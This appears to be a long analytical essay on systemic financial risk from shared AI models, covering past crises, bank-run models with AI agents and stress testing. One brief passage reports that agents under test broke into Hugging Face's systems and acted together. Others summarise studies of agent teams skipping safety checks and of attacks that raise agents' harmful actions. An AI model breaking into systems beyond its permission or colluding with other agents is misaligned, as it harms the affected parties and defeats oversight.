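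The number of such decisions can be large even when engineers act quickly. If ten banks each make 2,000 automated decisions an hour and the fault takes three hours to find, the model has made 60,000 decisions before anyone switches it off. If one in a hundred was a wrong payment that nobody can reverse, 600 losses remain after the repair. An assessor should enter these losses, along with any missed payments and forced sales, into a financial contagion model. Treating every bank that used the faulty AI as in default would overstate the damage.

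## Modelling how people, firms and AI agents react

Gai and Kapadia's model and most of the simulations that Upper surveyed leave out how banks react to events. Such models can show who loses money if everyone carries on as before. But real institutions try to protect themselves, and steps that are sensible for one can harm the others.

Suppose ten banks have each lent 10 to a securities dealer, and each can ask for its money back at any time. The dealer has 30 in cash and loans worth 80, so it can cover its debts of 100. But if it sells loans in a hurry, it gets only half their value. In a model where the banks always renew their lending, the dealer is sound. If five banks withdraw, however, it has to spend all its cash and sell loans worth 40 for 20 to repay them, which leaves it with loans worth 40 and debts of 50. A bank that expects five others to leave should therefore try to leave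 first, even if it thinks the dealer's business is good.

Historical data are a poor guide to how financial institutions behave in a crisis. Danielsson suggests that they try to maximise profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day care mostly about survival. Estimates based on past records therefore mostly describe ordinary days. In 2007, 2022 and 2023, people who knew about a hazard misjudged how others would behave in a crisis.

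### August 2007: funds with the same shares

Quantitative funds use computer models to choose investments. A common type buys shares that its model rates as cheap and sells short an equal value of shares that it rates as expensive. To sell shares short, the fund borrows them, sells them and buys them back later. The fund makes money if the shares it bought do better than the shares it sold short, whether the market rises or falls.

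In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful of these funds had record losses. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 percent of its value. Yet the US stock market rose on two of the funds' three worst days.

In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) reconstructed the week by simulating a simple strategy of buying shares that had just done badly and selling short those that had just done well. It lost 1.16 percent on 7 August, 2.83 percent on 8 August and 2.86 percent on 9 August, then gained 5.92 percent on 10 August. Funds magnified such returns by borrowing. A fund that quadrupled them would have lost 25 percent if it had sold everything on the evening of 9 August, but only about 7 percent if it had waited one more day.

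Khandani and Lo think one or more large funds or trading desks had to close their positions quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more security. Closing them meant selling the shares they owned and buying back the ones they had sold short, which moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds then cut their positions too. In a second paper with the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), Khandani and Lo identified a small wave of selling from 10:45 to 11:30 on the morning of 1 August and a longer one from the start of trading on 6 August until 1 pm. From 8 August, traders who normally profit by buying what others need to sell also seem to have withdrawn. Khandani and Lo infer this from a simulated version of that trading strategy, which lost heavily that week but made money before and after.

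There had been signs of crowding for years. The simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007, which suggests that more money was going into the same opportunities. In 2005, Lo and three colleagues concluded that systemic risk from hedge funds was rising. But the funds' risk models relied on price movements from periods when their competitors were not all selling at once. Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, told the Financial Times that the firm was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". On the bell curve that many risk models assume, a daily loss of even 7 standard deviations should happen about once in three billion years, so the models were almost certainly wrong.

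The explanation remains a hypothesis. Khandani and Lo had no records of which funds traded, and nobody has publicly established who sold first.

### September 2022: pension funds that needed cash

British pension schemes that promise fixed pensions owe money decades into the future. When long-term interest rates fall, they need to set aside more today. To protect themselves, many schemes bought long-dated UK government bonds, known as gilts, whose prices rise when rates fall. They often borrowed to buy more, an approach called liability-driven investment (LDI). If gilt prices fall, the lenders ask for more security, and an LDI fund without enough cash has to sell gilts.

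On 23 September 2022, the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. The yield on 30-year gilts, which rises when their price falls, went from below 4 percent on 22 September to above 5 percent on 28 September. Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament that the four-day rise was more than twice the largest since 2000. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds sold gilts to raise cash, which lowered prices and triggered further demands for cash. By the Bank's account, the funds might soon have had to sell at least another £50 billion of gilts, in a market that had recently averaged £12 billion of trades a day. On 28 September the Bank promised to buy gilts, and the 30-year yield fell by about a percentage point that day. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts before stopping on 14 October.

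The Bank knew about the borrowing. In 2018 its Financial Policy Committee examined debt outside the banking system, including whether pension funds and others could meet sudden demands for cash. The Pensions Regulator then surveyed schemes about their borrowing and cash reserves in 2019. But to foresee the crisis, officials would also have needed to work out what would happen to gilt prices if many funds sold the same bonds in the same few days to raise cash.

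A check of the schemes' long-term finances would have shown that most were better off, because higher yields had reduced the value of the pensions they had promised, typically by more than their investments had lost. But they could not use this gain to meet a demand for cash within days. The problem was worst in pooled LDI funds, which made up roughly 15 percent of the market. Each served many small schemes, whose trustees often needed a week or more to send extra money. A model of the crisis would therefore have needed to include how long trustees take to approve a payment.

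### March 2023: depositors who left in a day

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds when interest rates were low. When rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. By the end of that year, the bank had about $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to keep until they matured. Accounting rules did not require it to deduct these losses from its capital, which was about $16 billion.

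Supervisors had noticed the risk. In November 2022 they told the bank that its simulations of interest-rate risk were unreliable, and it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed. These details come from the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, which Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, published in April 2023.

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and were waiting to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $16.7 billion in deposits over ten days in 2008. International liquidity rules assume that over 30 days of a crisis, companies will withdraw 40 percent of the uninsured deposits they do not need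 for daily business.

About 94 percent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits exceeded the government insurance limit. A start-up with $5 million in its account could move the money in minutes at almost no cost, and might be unable to pay its staff if it waited. Many of the start-ups that banked there had the same investors and received the same advice to withdraw their money. Barr's review concluded that social media, closely connected depositors and technology might have permanently changed the speed of bank runs.

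Managers had also made an optimistic assumption about their customers. In April 2022 they changed the bank's model to assume that deposits would stay longer, which made its interest-rate risk look smaller although it still held the same bonds. The review found little support for the change. An assessor who checked only the value of the bonds would have missed this assumption.

### A model of running and staying

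Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model the choice that these depositors and funds faced. Each investor can either run, by selling assets or withdrawing funding, or stay. The system's resilience, θ, is the share of investors who would have to run to cause a crisis. Running has a payoff of zero. Staying costs c, for example to finance the investment, and earns b if there is no crisis, so its payoff is b − c without a crisis and −c with one.

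Nobody knows θ exactly, but each investor has an estimate of it. Investors who are undecided between running and staying do not know how many others will run, so in the model they treat every share from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The chance that too few will run to cause a crisis is then θ, and staying is worth bθ − c on average. An investor is undecided when this equals zero, which gives the critical level of resilience:

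θ* = c/b

If b is 10 and c is 4, the critical level is 40 percent. A system that can survive a run by up to 35 percent of its investors will still collapse, because more than 35 percent will run for fear that others will.

AI could change this outcome in three ways. First, it could make each investor's estimate more accurate. Suppose estimates can be wrong by up to 10 percentage points in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. The first investors run when the system's resilience falls to 48 percent, and everyone runs once it falls to 28 percent. If errors are at most 1 point, nobody runs until resilience falls to 40.8 percent, and everyone runs by 38.8 percent. The critical level is still 40 percent, and fewer investors run unnecessarily, but a supervisor who watches for early withdrawals would have much less warning.

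The second is through common data. When public information is accurate enough compared with what investors know privately, they may all stay or all run, in either case because they expect the others to do the same. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI systems are prone to this because they share training data, designs and market information. This effect partly conflicts with the first, since better private information makes investors rely less on public information. The result depends on whether AI mainly improves what each investor knows privately or what they all know.

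The third is speed. Suppose people who try to run succeed with probability p, because some are too slow, while AI systems always succeed. If μ (mu) is the share of investors that use AI, the critical level becomes

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ]

With the same costs as before and p at one half, the critical level is 20 percent if all investors are human, 30 percent if half use AI and 40 percent if all do. A system with a resilience of 25 percent would survive in the first case and collapse in the other two, even though investors have the same information and preferences in all three. If people could run as quickly and reliably as AI agents, replacing them with AI would not change the critical level. Silicon Valley Bank's customers, who could move money by phone, were already close to that point.

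The model shows the direction of these effects but not their size, because Danielsson and Uthemann do not estimate the costs or probabilities from data. It also allows only two choices, neither of which is buying to steady the market. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that AI's advantage in predicting crises may not extend to unprecedented ones, where its estimates could be poor just when accuracy matters most.

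AI systems might coordinate without exchanging messages. If one withdraws funding and prices move, others may treat the price change as information and withdraw theirs too. If they keep learning from the market, Danielsson expects that they will in effect train one another, in a way that supervisors may be unable to see.

Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, doubts that people will be able to reliably predict how AI agents behave, because the agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand how the agents decide. If he is right, an assessor has to observe an AI system in simulated crises rather than just ask it what it would do, as they might ask a bank's treasurer. The simulations must include false information as well as accurate information, because in one simulated market, AI traders that had kept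 prices accurate drove them away from true value after reading false commentary.

### The same shock on a calm day and in a crisis

Reactions also depend on what else is happening. Danielsson calls it a "double coincidence" when a shock that a system could manage on a calm day arrives during a crisis, and the two make each other worse.

In November 2023, criminals disabled computers at the US arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. The US arm could not settle some of its trades in US government bonds and temporarily owed $9 billion to another bank, BNY Mellon. Its parent company supplied the money, and the market continued to function. Danielsson gives 16 March 2020 as one example of a worse date for a cyber attack, when the pandemic had set off a worldwide rush for cash. Crisis teams at banks and central banks would already have been busy. An attack that disabled payment systems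 might also have stopped a central bank from getting emergency money to the banks that needed it.

A financial system may seem able to manage attacks of a given size only because all the attacks so far fell on calm days. If markets are under stress on 1 percent of days and attacks come at random, there is a 37 percent chance that a hundred separate attacks will all fall on calm days. A patient attacker can do much better than chance at hitting a stressed day, because stress is visible in market prices and in banks' use of central bank loans. An attacker might also create stress first, for example by spreading a false report that a bank is failing. False news has moved markets before. In 1814, the London stock market rose after a man in uniform arrived in Dover with a false report of Napoleon's death.

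Assessors would do better to estimate the damage from a cyber attack separately for calm and stressed conditions. If an attack would cost $1 billion on a calm day and $500 billion in a crisis, and 1 percent of days are in a crisis, the average cost is about $6 billion. More than four fifths of this comes from the rare crisis days, which an assessor's records may not include. Danielsson's conclusion that rating a cyber threat by its severity is the wrong test goes too far, because the size of a shock still matters in each state of the market, as Acemoglu and colleagues' work on small and large losses shows. There is also no clear case so far of a cyber attack causing a financial crisis, and Danielsson himself says that firms contain most attacks.

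The same applies to an AI outage. On an ordinary day, a bank's staff may be able to check the most urgent payments by hand. If the outage happens while frightened customers are moving their savings, there will be more payments to check, more of them will be unusual, and some of the staff will be busy with the crisis.

### What Bailey and Barr warned about

Two officials who dealt with these earlier crises have since warned about AI. Andrew Bailey was governor of the Bank of England during the gilt crisis and now also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB). On 28 August 2026 he wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of large economies, expressing concern that "a large shock or combination of shocks could concurrently trigger multiple vulnerabilities" (quoted in Richter, 2026, *AI, Leverage out the Wazoo, Sky-High Asset Prices, Private Credit, Interconnectedness*).

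Bailey listed several of these vulnerabilities. AI companies and large cloud companies were investing in one another, share prices were high, and investors were borrowing more to buy shares. Some hedge funds with borrowed money held both shares and government bonds, so losses in one market could force them to sell in the other. The FSB's (2026) summary of the letter says that the most immediate concern about the most advanced AI was its possible effect on cyber attacks. Bailey wrote that this "could undermine market confidence system-wide" (Randall, 2026, *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*). If confidence fails, the damage could extend well beyond the firms that the attackers reach. He also asked financial firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber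 risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*).

Barr, still a Federal Reserve governor, has concentrated on trading and deposits. In February 2025 he warned that widespread use of generative AI could lead to "herding behavior and the concentration of risk", and that agents told to maximise profit might converge on the same strategies (quoted in RegReport, *Fed top supervisor urges approach of ‘agility, flexibility’ by regulators*, 2025). He returned to the subject in Milan on 16 November 2026, in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (Barr, 2026). It was his fourth speech within a year to be entirely about AI.

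In that speech, Barr said that traders who use a few models with overlapping training data might respond to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated data could then disrupt markets. But he added that few firms yet let generative AI trade on its own, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He also said that customers' AI agents might notice better interest rates or signs of trouble and move deposits automatically. He warned that this could make a bank run happen within minutes, according to the Hong Kong news service 信報財經新聞 in *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026).

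Large banks had already found AI agents trying to act in retail accounts, and had no way to verify that the customers had authorised them. A bank under pressure must therefore either carry out instructions that may be fraudulent or block them and risk convincing genuine customers that it has run out of money.

Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, is more sceptical, because technical obstacles and the inertia of depositors make it unlikely that agents will soon move large amounts of deposits out of banks. Inertia is a strong protection today. Someone with $10,000 in an account that pays 0.5 percent could earn another $350 a year at a bank that pays 4 percent, but many people never get round to moving. An agent could move the money for them. Banks estimate how long deposits will stay from how people behave, so those estimates could become unreliable as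 more customers delegate the decision to agents, much as Silicon Valley Bank's did when its customers had a reason to withdraw quickly.

### How groups of AI agents behave

Experiments are beginning to show how AI agents behave in groups. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) examines why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act instead. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored a problem or passed it on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

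Psychologists have found the same effect in people. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85 percent went for help before the voice cut off, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others could hear. Even so, if five people each have a 31 percent chance of acting and decide independently, there is an 84 percent chance that at least one will act. Five copies of the same AI model might all make the same decision, and then the chance that at least one acts could be as low as 31 percent.

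A second study, *Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026), simulated four settings in which users shared resources. The group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone, likely because an agent working for one user has little reason to consider how that user's gain harms the others. A bank's cash is also a shared resource, and depositors' agents could together empty it if each did its job well. Sharing one agent may therefore help in some settings, though it would also expose all users to the same errors.

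Both studies used simulated tasks, so they are better evidence that such effects exist than of how large they would be in a bank or a hospital. At least one real incident has also occurred. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. The evaluator METR found that many of the agents had communicated and acted together, which tests of single agents would not have shown.

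### Reactions to include in an AI assessment

An assessment of a shared AI model should cover what its users, their customers and the authorities would do after a fault. The table lists reactions that could each be reasonable for one organisation.

| Reaction | Why one organisation might choose it | What could happen if many do |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the model | It prevents further errors | The same work stops everywhere on one day |
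| Switch to another model | It keeps the service running | The substitute is overloaded, or everyone now depends on its errors |
| Return to manual work | Staff can use their own judgement | There are too few staff, or they are out of practice |
| Reject work from affected partners | It keeps errors out | Sound payments, orders or test results also wait |
| Withdraw money or cut credit | It avoids a loss if the affected firm fails | A firm with only a technical fault runs out of cash |
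| Block requests from AI agents | It stops unauthorised actions | Genuine customers lose access and may panic |
| Say nothing about the fault | It protects the firm's reputation | Other users keep relying on the faulty model |
| Order all users to stop (a regulator) | It limits harm quickly | Users with no fallback have to stop too |

Suspending a faulty model can do more harm than the fault itself. Suppose eleven banks each screen 200,000 payments a day with the same model, and a fault makes it wrongly block 1 percent of them, or 22,000 payments a day in total. If six banks suspend the model and their staff can check only a tenth of the payments by hand, 1,080,000 payments will be waiting by the end of the day. Even if a delay does only a tenth as much harm as a wrongful block, the suspension does about five times as much harm as the fault did across all eleven banks. The six banks could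 instead let payments through unchecked, which might work well for them until criminals noticed the missing checks.

People's ability to work without AI may also decline while the AI is working well. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the decline. The result still gives assessors reason to measure how well staff now perform without AI, because records from before its introduction may overstate their current ability.

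For each party, the assessor should write down what it would see, what it could do, what would make it act and how long it would take to act. The assessor can then work through a scenario in rounds, letting each party respond to what the others did in the previous round, and repeat it with different assumptions. Some parties should have the option to help, as the buyers who returned on 10 August 2007 and the Bank of England in 2022 did. If a small change in when parties act turns a brief disruption into a collapse, the assessor should report that sensitivity alongside any single estimate of the damage.

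The length of each round in the model matters too. LDI funds needed cash within days, and some trustees took more than a week to send it. An AI agent might move a customer's deposit in seconds, while a bank's managers need two hours to meet and decide what to do. A model that updates once a day would show the transfer and the managers' decision happening at the same time.

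## Stress testing the whole system

A stress test estimates how a chosen severe scenario would affect a firm or a system. An assessor can use one to combine the dependency map, the measured correlations, the model of how losses spread and the likely reactions. Banks and their supervisors ran many stress tests before 2008, and most of the results were reassuring.

### Three tests that reassured wrongly

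In *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (2012), Claudio Borio, Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis of the Bank for International Settlements wrote that they knew of no test of a whole banking system that had revealed its weaknesses before the crisis. Most of the models behind these tests treated a large shock as a multiple of a small one. If a 1 percent fall in output usually adds £2 billion to loan losses, the estimated loss from a 5 percent fall is £10 billion. Such models don't include a point at which lenders refuse to renew banks' funding and banks have to sell assets, because the data came from years when this didn't happen.

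The inputs also understated risk in calm conditions. Late in a boom, asset prices are high and few borrowers default, so measured risk is low just when the danger is greatest. Borio and his colleagues concluded that stress tests are poor early warnings but can be useful once a crisis has begun, when the authorities need to know how much more capital each bank needs. By contrast, *Stress tests and ways forward* (Hałaj, 2026), a lecture by a stress-test specialist at the ECB, describes the tests as established tools for preventing crises as well as resolving them.

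Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which own or guarantee a large share of US mortgages, had their own stress test. From 2002, their regulator calculated every quarter whether each company had enough capital to survive ten years of heavy defaults and large changes in interest rates. Both were still passing in early 2008. The government took them over that September and eventually provided more than $180 billion.

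*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), by Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, examines the regulator's model. The regulator had used older loans to estimate how borrowers behave, and it never updated those estimates while the rule was in force, although lending had changed and new data kept arriving. It also assumed too mild a path for house prices. The model was therefore wrong about both terms in Gerardi and Willen's earlier equation, the sensitivity of foreclosures to house prices and the path of those prices.

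A test of AI can go out of date in the same way. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* report of April 2025 notes that some advanced models learn automatically from new data, so their outputs can change over time. If a supervisor tests a bank's model in January, the results may reveal little about how the model behaves in December.

Iceland's three large banks, by contrast, collapsed within a few days in October 2008 because foreign lenders stopped renewing their loans and Iceland's central bank did not have enough foreign currency to replace them. That August, an IMF assessment had found that the banks' reported capital was above the legal minimum and that stress tests suggested the system was resilient, although it also warned of growing vulnerabilities. The calculations compared capital with possible losses on loans, shares and currencies. This method assumed that a bank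 with enough capital could keep borrowing. The reported capital also overstated the losses the banks could absorb. A parliamentary commission later found that about a quarter of it depended on loans the banks had made to buyers of their own shares.

### Asking firms what they would do

The Bank of England ran its system-wide exploratory scenario from June 2023 to November 2024 to try to include what those tests had left out. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and clearing houses. The Bank gave them all the same hypothetical ten days of market turmoil, in which government bond yields rose sharply, corporate bonds fell and a hedge fund failed.

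The Bank asked each firm how much it would lose, as an ordinary stress test would, but also what it would sell, where it would look for cash and whom it would stop lending to. Its staff then compared the answers and ran a second round, in which each firm responded to a scenario that took account of the others' actions.

Firms other than banks would have needed about £94 billion in cash, largely because lenders and trading partners would have demanded more security. Some of these firms planned to borrow it through repos from banks that did not intend to lend more. Each plan was reasonable by itself, and the conflict appeared only when the Bank compared the borrowers' plans with the lenders'. In the sterling corporate bond market, firms planned to sell more than others were willing to buy. The government bond market held up better, partly because the LDI funds used by pension funds had built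 up larger reserves since the 2022 crisis.

The exercise covered a single scenario and relied on what managers, in calm conditions, said they would do in a crisis. In *Review of the analytical framework supporting financial policy*, Bank staff Bush, Hüser and colleagues acknowledge that no single model follows a shock all the way through the financial system to the wider economy. They therefore propose to "join the dots" between partial models, data on exposures and firms' own accounts of how they would respond. They also want to build models of the whole system so that the Bank can try new scenarios without asking dozens of firms each time, though it would still consult firms to check its assumptions about behaviour.

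Where firms leave decisions to AI, the tester can run the AI inside the scenario instead of asking managers. The ECB did this on a small scale with simulated investors who had to decide whether to withdraw money from a fund. Some used language models, and others used Q-learning, an older method that learns by trial and error. The ECB's researchers concluded that financial stability may depend as much on the kind of AI that investors use as on economic conditions. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested groups of language-model agents in simulated bank runs, debt renewals and crowdfunding. The groups were fragile even though nobody had told the agents to destabilise anything.

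### Ten banks on one day

The example of ten banks that screen payments with AI is small enough to test completely. Today each bank owes 1 to each of the other nine, so it expects to pay 9 and receive 9. Each also holds a cash buffer of 5. A failed screen blocks all of its bank's outgoing payments, but the bank can still receive money.

All ten banks pass when tested one at a time, but this result is misleading. A bank whose screen fails receives 9, pays nothing and ends the day with 14, so it appears to have more cash than before. Each of the other nine is short by 1 and has 5 to cover it.

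If k screens fail, each remaining bank receives k less than it expected and must cover the shortfall from its buffer of 5. With five failures, the other five banks use up their buffers but still pay everyone in full. With six, the other four are each short by 6, which is more than their buffers can cover, so none of the ten banks can pay in full.

Eisenberg and Noe's payment formula gives the size of the damage. Each of the four banks can pay out only its buffer of 5 and what it receives from the other three. If each pays p in total, divided equally among its nine creditors, then p = 5 + 3p/9, so p = 7.5. The four banks together pay 30, compared with 36 if they had enough cash. The sixth failure reduces the day's payments by 15, compared with 9 for each of the first five.

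| Screens that fail | Healthy banks that hold back | Buffer at each bank | Shortfall at each remaining bank | Payments made, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 63 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 40.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 30 |

The third and fourth rows show a day when market stress has already reduced every buffer from 5 to 3. The system can now absorb at most three failures, and a fourth spreads to every bank. The Bank of England is concerned about such combinations. In July 2026 it judged that vulnerabilities unrelated to AI had become more likely to cause trouble at the same time, according to Sky News' *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence, Bank of England says* (2026).

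In the last row, five screens fail and the other five banks have just enough cash. One of them notices that half its expected payments are missing and keeps its money until it knows why. The other four are now short by 6, as if a sixth screen had failed. Danielsson lists uncertainty about payments, hoarding of cash and failed settlement as the ways a cyber attack can worsen a crisis, and all three appear here although only five screens are faulty.

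The cash has piled up at the banks that cannot send it, so this is a shortage of ready money and need not become a loss. How bad the shortage gets also depends on the rule a bank follows when it is short of cash, which its accounts do not show. The table assumes that the bank pays what it can. If it pays nobody until it can pay everybody, the sixth failure stops all payments, and the total falls from 45 to zero.

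### Working backwards from the collapse

In a reverse stress test, the assessor starts from the failure of the system and looks for the smallest shock that would cause it. Let b be the buffer at each bank, k the number of failed screens and h the number of healthy banks that hold back their payments. As long as at least one other bank remains, the trouble spreads to every bank if

k + h > b

With buffers of 5, any combination of failed and cautious banks that adds up to six is enough, whether six, five or three of them have failed. With buffers of 3, two failed banks and two cautious ones are enough.

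The assessor then asks how each combination could come about. Six independent failures on one day are too unlikely to worry about, but if six of the banks share a model, a single fault in it causes the smallest dangerous shock, six failed screens. Without the dependency map, the assessor would probably have dismissed that shock as too unlikely.

The result of a forward test of the same banks would depend heavily on which scenario the tester chose. With buffers of 5 and no hoarding, the system pays its debts after five failures but not after six. The reverse test finds this boundary, and so shows that a system that passes the five-failure scenario could not absorb a sixth.

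Working backwards also helps when nobody can list every way an AI model might fail. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites as an inspiration the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which used fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a nuclear disaster. But the report warns that such methods assume engineers can identify most failures in advance. The ten-bank calculation can be done without knowing why a screen fails. But whoever runs it must know that screens can block payments, and it would miss a harm that nobody had thought to include, such as screens letting fraud through.

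Tests of individual AI models can supply the probabilities. Suppose security testers find that a certain false message makes a screening model block all payments in 80 percent of attempts, and an attacker sends it to six banks that each run a copy of the model. All six banks stop paying 80 percent of the time if the copies always respond in the same way, but only 26 percent of the time if they respond independently. With buffers of 5, the identical response is therefore about three times as dangerous.

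On a stressed day, when buffers are 3 and four failures are enough to cause a collapse, independent copies become more dangerous than identical ones. At least four of the six independent copies fail 90 percent of the time, while identical copies still cause a collapse 80 percent of the time. The testers' figure of 80 percent is therefore little help in judging the danger to the system until somebody combines it with the buffers and a measure of how similarly the copies behave.

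### Proposals for AI stress tests

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, by Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen, proposes a Macroprudential AI Stress Test for financial markets. Supervisors would simulate an extreme error in the information that AI systems share, measure how similar the systems are, and include the second-round effects of AI systems learning from prices that other AI systems have moved. Firms with highly correlated models would have to hold more capital.

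To follow the risk between tests, the paper suggests an AI Monoculture Index:

AMI = φρβ

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is how closely their AI signals agree, and β is how strongly prices feed back into the values the AI is meant to predict. The paper's estimates are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.28, which give an index of about 0.12.

To estimate losses, the paper divides the index by the price impact of trading, which is how far an order of a given size moves the market. If the result is r, losses in a severe fall are multiplied by 1/(1 − r). The paper puts r between 0.15 and 0.35, so a 10 percent fall would become a fall of 11.8 to 15.4 percent. An index of 0.12 is compatible with that whole range because the price impact is also uncertain. In the paper's model, wider use of AI also lowers the price impact, so the multiplier can rise faster than the index.

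The paper estimates the inputs indirectly. It derives ρ and φ from the quarterly shareholdings that large US investors have to disclose, which can become more alike for reasons other than AI. It tries to allow for some of these, including index investing. It estimates β from how long prices stay away from analysts' estimates of value, and concedes that this may partly reflect ordinary learning by investors. The paper calls its policy proposals conditional on the model, and the index is conditional on it too.

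A simulation of AI financial advisers casts doubt on a simpler kind of index, based on how few companies supply the models. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models many clients whose AI agents choose among 20 shares and cash. Each agent forms opinions that depend partly on its model's supplier, then checks the client's risk every day and trades. The simulated share prices are based on 8,312 days of real returns from 1990 to 2022, plus the effect of the agents' own trades.

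Kohli started from data showing that one company had 80.5 percent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. At that concentration, the agents' opinions were equivalent to only about two independent opinions, however many clients there were. Spreading the clients evenly across suppliers would raise this to only about 3.5, because different models' opinions still have much in common.

Yet automatic risk rules made market-wide selling worse, while greater concentration did not. An agent that sells one share usually buys another, so shared opinions crowd investors into particular shares without moving the whole market much. Under one such risk rule, an agent aims to keep the volatility of a client's portfolio below 12 percent. If volatility rises to 24 percent, the agent halves the client's shareholdings, however it rates the shares. Every agent with a similar rule sells on the same day, which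 raises volatility further and triggers more rules.

The simulated agents sold far more in bad weeks than a traditional automated adviser that used the same opinions but reviewed each client only every 21 trading days. In the worst 1 percent of five-day periods, their effect on the market was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large. The difference was barely visible in ordinary weeks, so a supervisor who watched everyday volatility would have seen little to worry about.

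The two papers differ partly because Meng and Chen's market has one risky asset and Kohli's has twenty. With a single asset, investors who share a pessimistic opinion have nothing else to buy, so a shared opinion always moves the whole market. A test of advisers who choose among shares needs several assets, but one may be enough to test a run from shares into cash. Concentration still mattered in Kohli's model for a different hazard. An attacker who took control of one supplier did about 5.7 times as much damage at the measured concentration as in a diversified market.

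Kohli also built a warning index from the agents' total trading, public share returns and an estimate of price impact. In simulated markets not used to build it, the index explained 56 percent of the variation in how much the agents' selling moved the market in later bad periods. The correlation of the agents' opinions explained 12 percent, and the concentration of suppliers explained none. But the agents are equations that stand in for language models, and the same program generated all 240 markets, so the index has not been shown to predict a real sell-off.

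Some AI stress tests will also have to change several conditions at once. In the customer-service simulation of Nagaraj and Lee, an attack raises the chance of a harmful action at each step from 0.4 to 18 percent, raises the share of the damage that the firm cannot recover from 15 to 75 percent, and makes each action affect 2.5 times as much. Separately, these changes multiply the expected loss by 45, 5 and 2.5; together, they multiply it by more than 560. A tester who varied one condition at a time and added up the results would miss almost all of the increase.

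Their simulation also limits how many actions human reviewers can check. Reviewers stop 90 percent of the harmful actions they check. If they can check 20 a day and the agents attempt 20, they stop 18. If an attack makes the agents attempt 200, they still stop 18, and the remaining 182 go through. Under *R-BED*, a method Srivastava (2026) proposes for evaluating single AI systems, a safeguard such as a bank's fallback screen would get credit only after somebody has shown that it works under realistic failure.

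### What authorities have asked for and begun

In January 2026, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the financial authorities' "wait-and-see" approach to AI and said it exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee recommended AI-specific stress tests to assess how well the system would cope with a market shock caused by AI.

British authorities already had some of the necessary tools. In an April 2025 report, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which is responsible for the stability of the whole UK financial system, set out how it planned to monitor AI. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) notes that the report identified dependence on a few suppliers of models and computing as a possible source of systemic risk. Under a separate regime, the Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial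 system, and regulators then oversee them. In May 2026 the Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury issued a joint statement on advanced AI and cyber attacks that restated what they expect of firms on governance, suppliers and recovery.

UK financial firms must also set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the longest or most extensive disruption they could accept, and show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. Shelby argues that impact tolerances suit outages better than wrong answers. A bank might tolerate four hours without fraud screening, for example. If its screening model wrongly blocks 3 percent of 200,000 payments a day for three weeks, the bank blocks 126,000 sound payments without the service ever going down or triggering an alarm. Shelby proposes that firms decide in advance how inaccurate a model must become before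 they treat the service as having failed.

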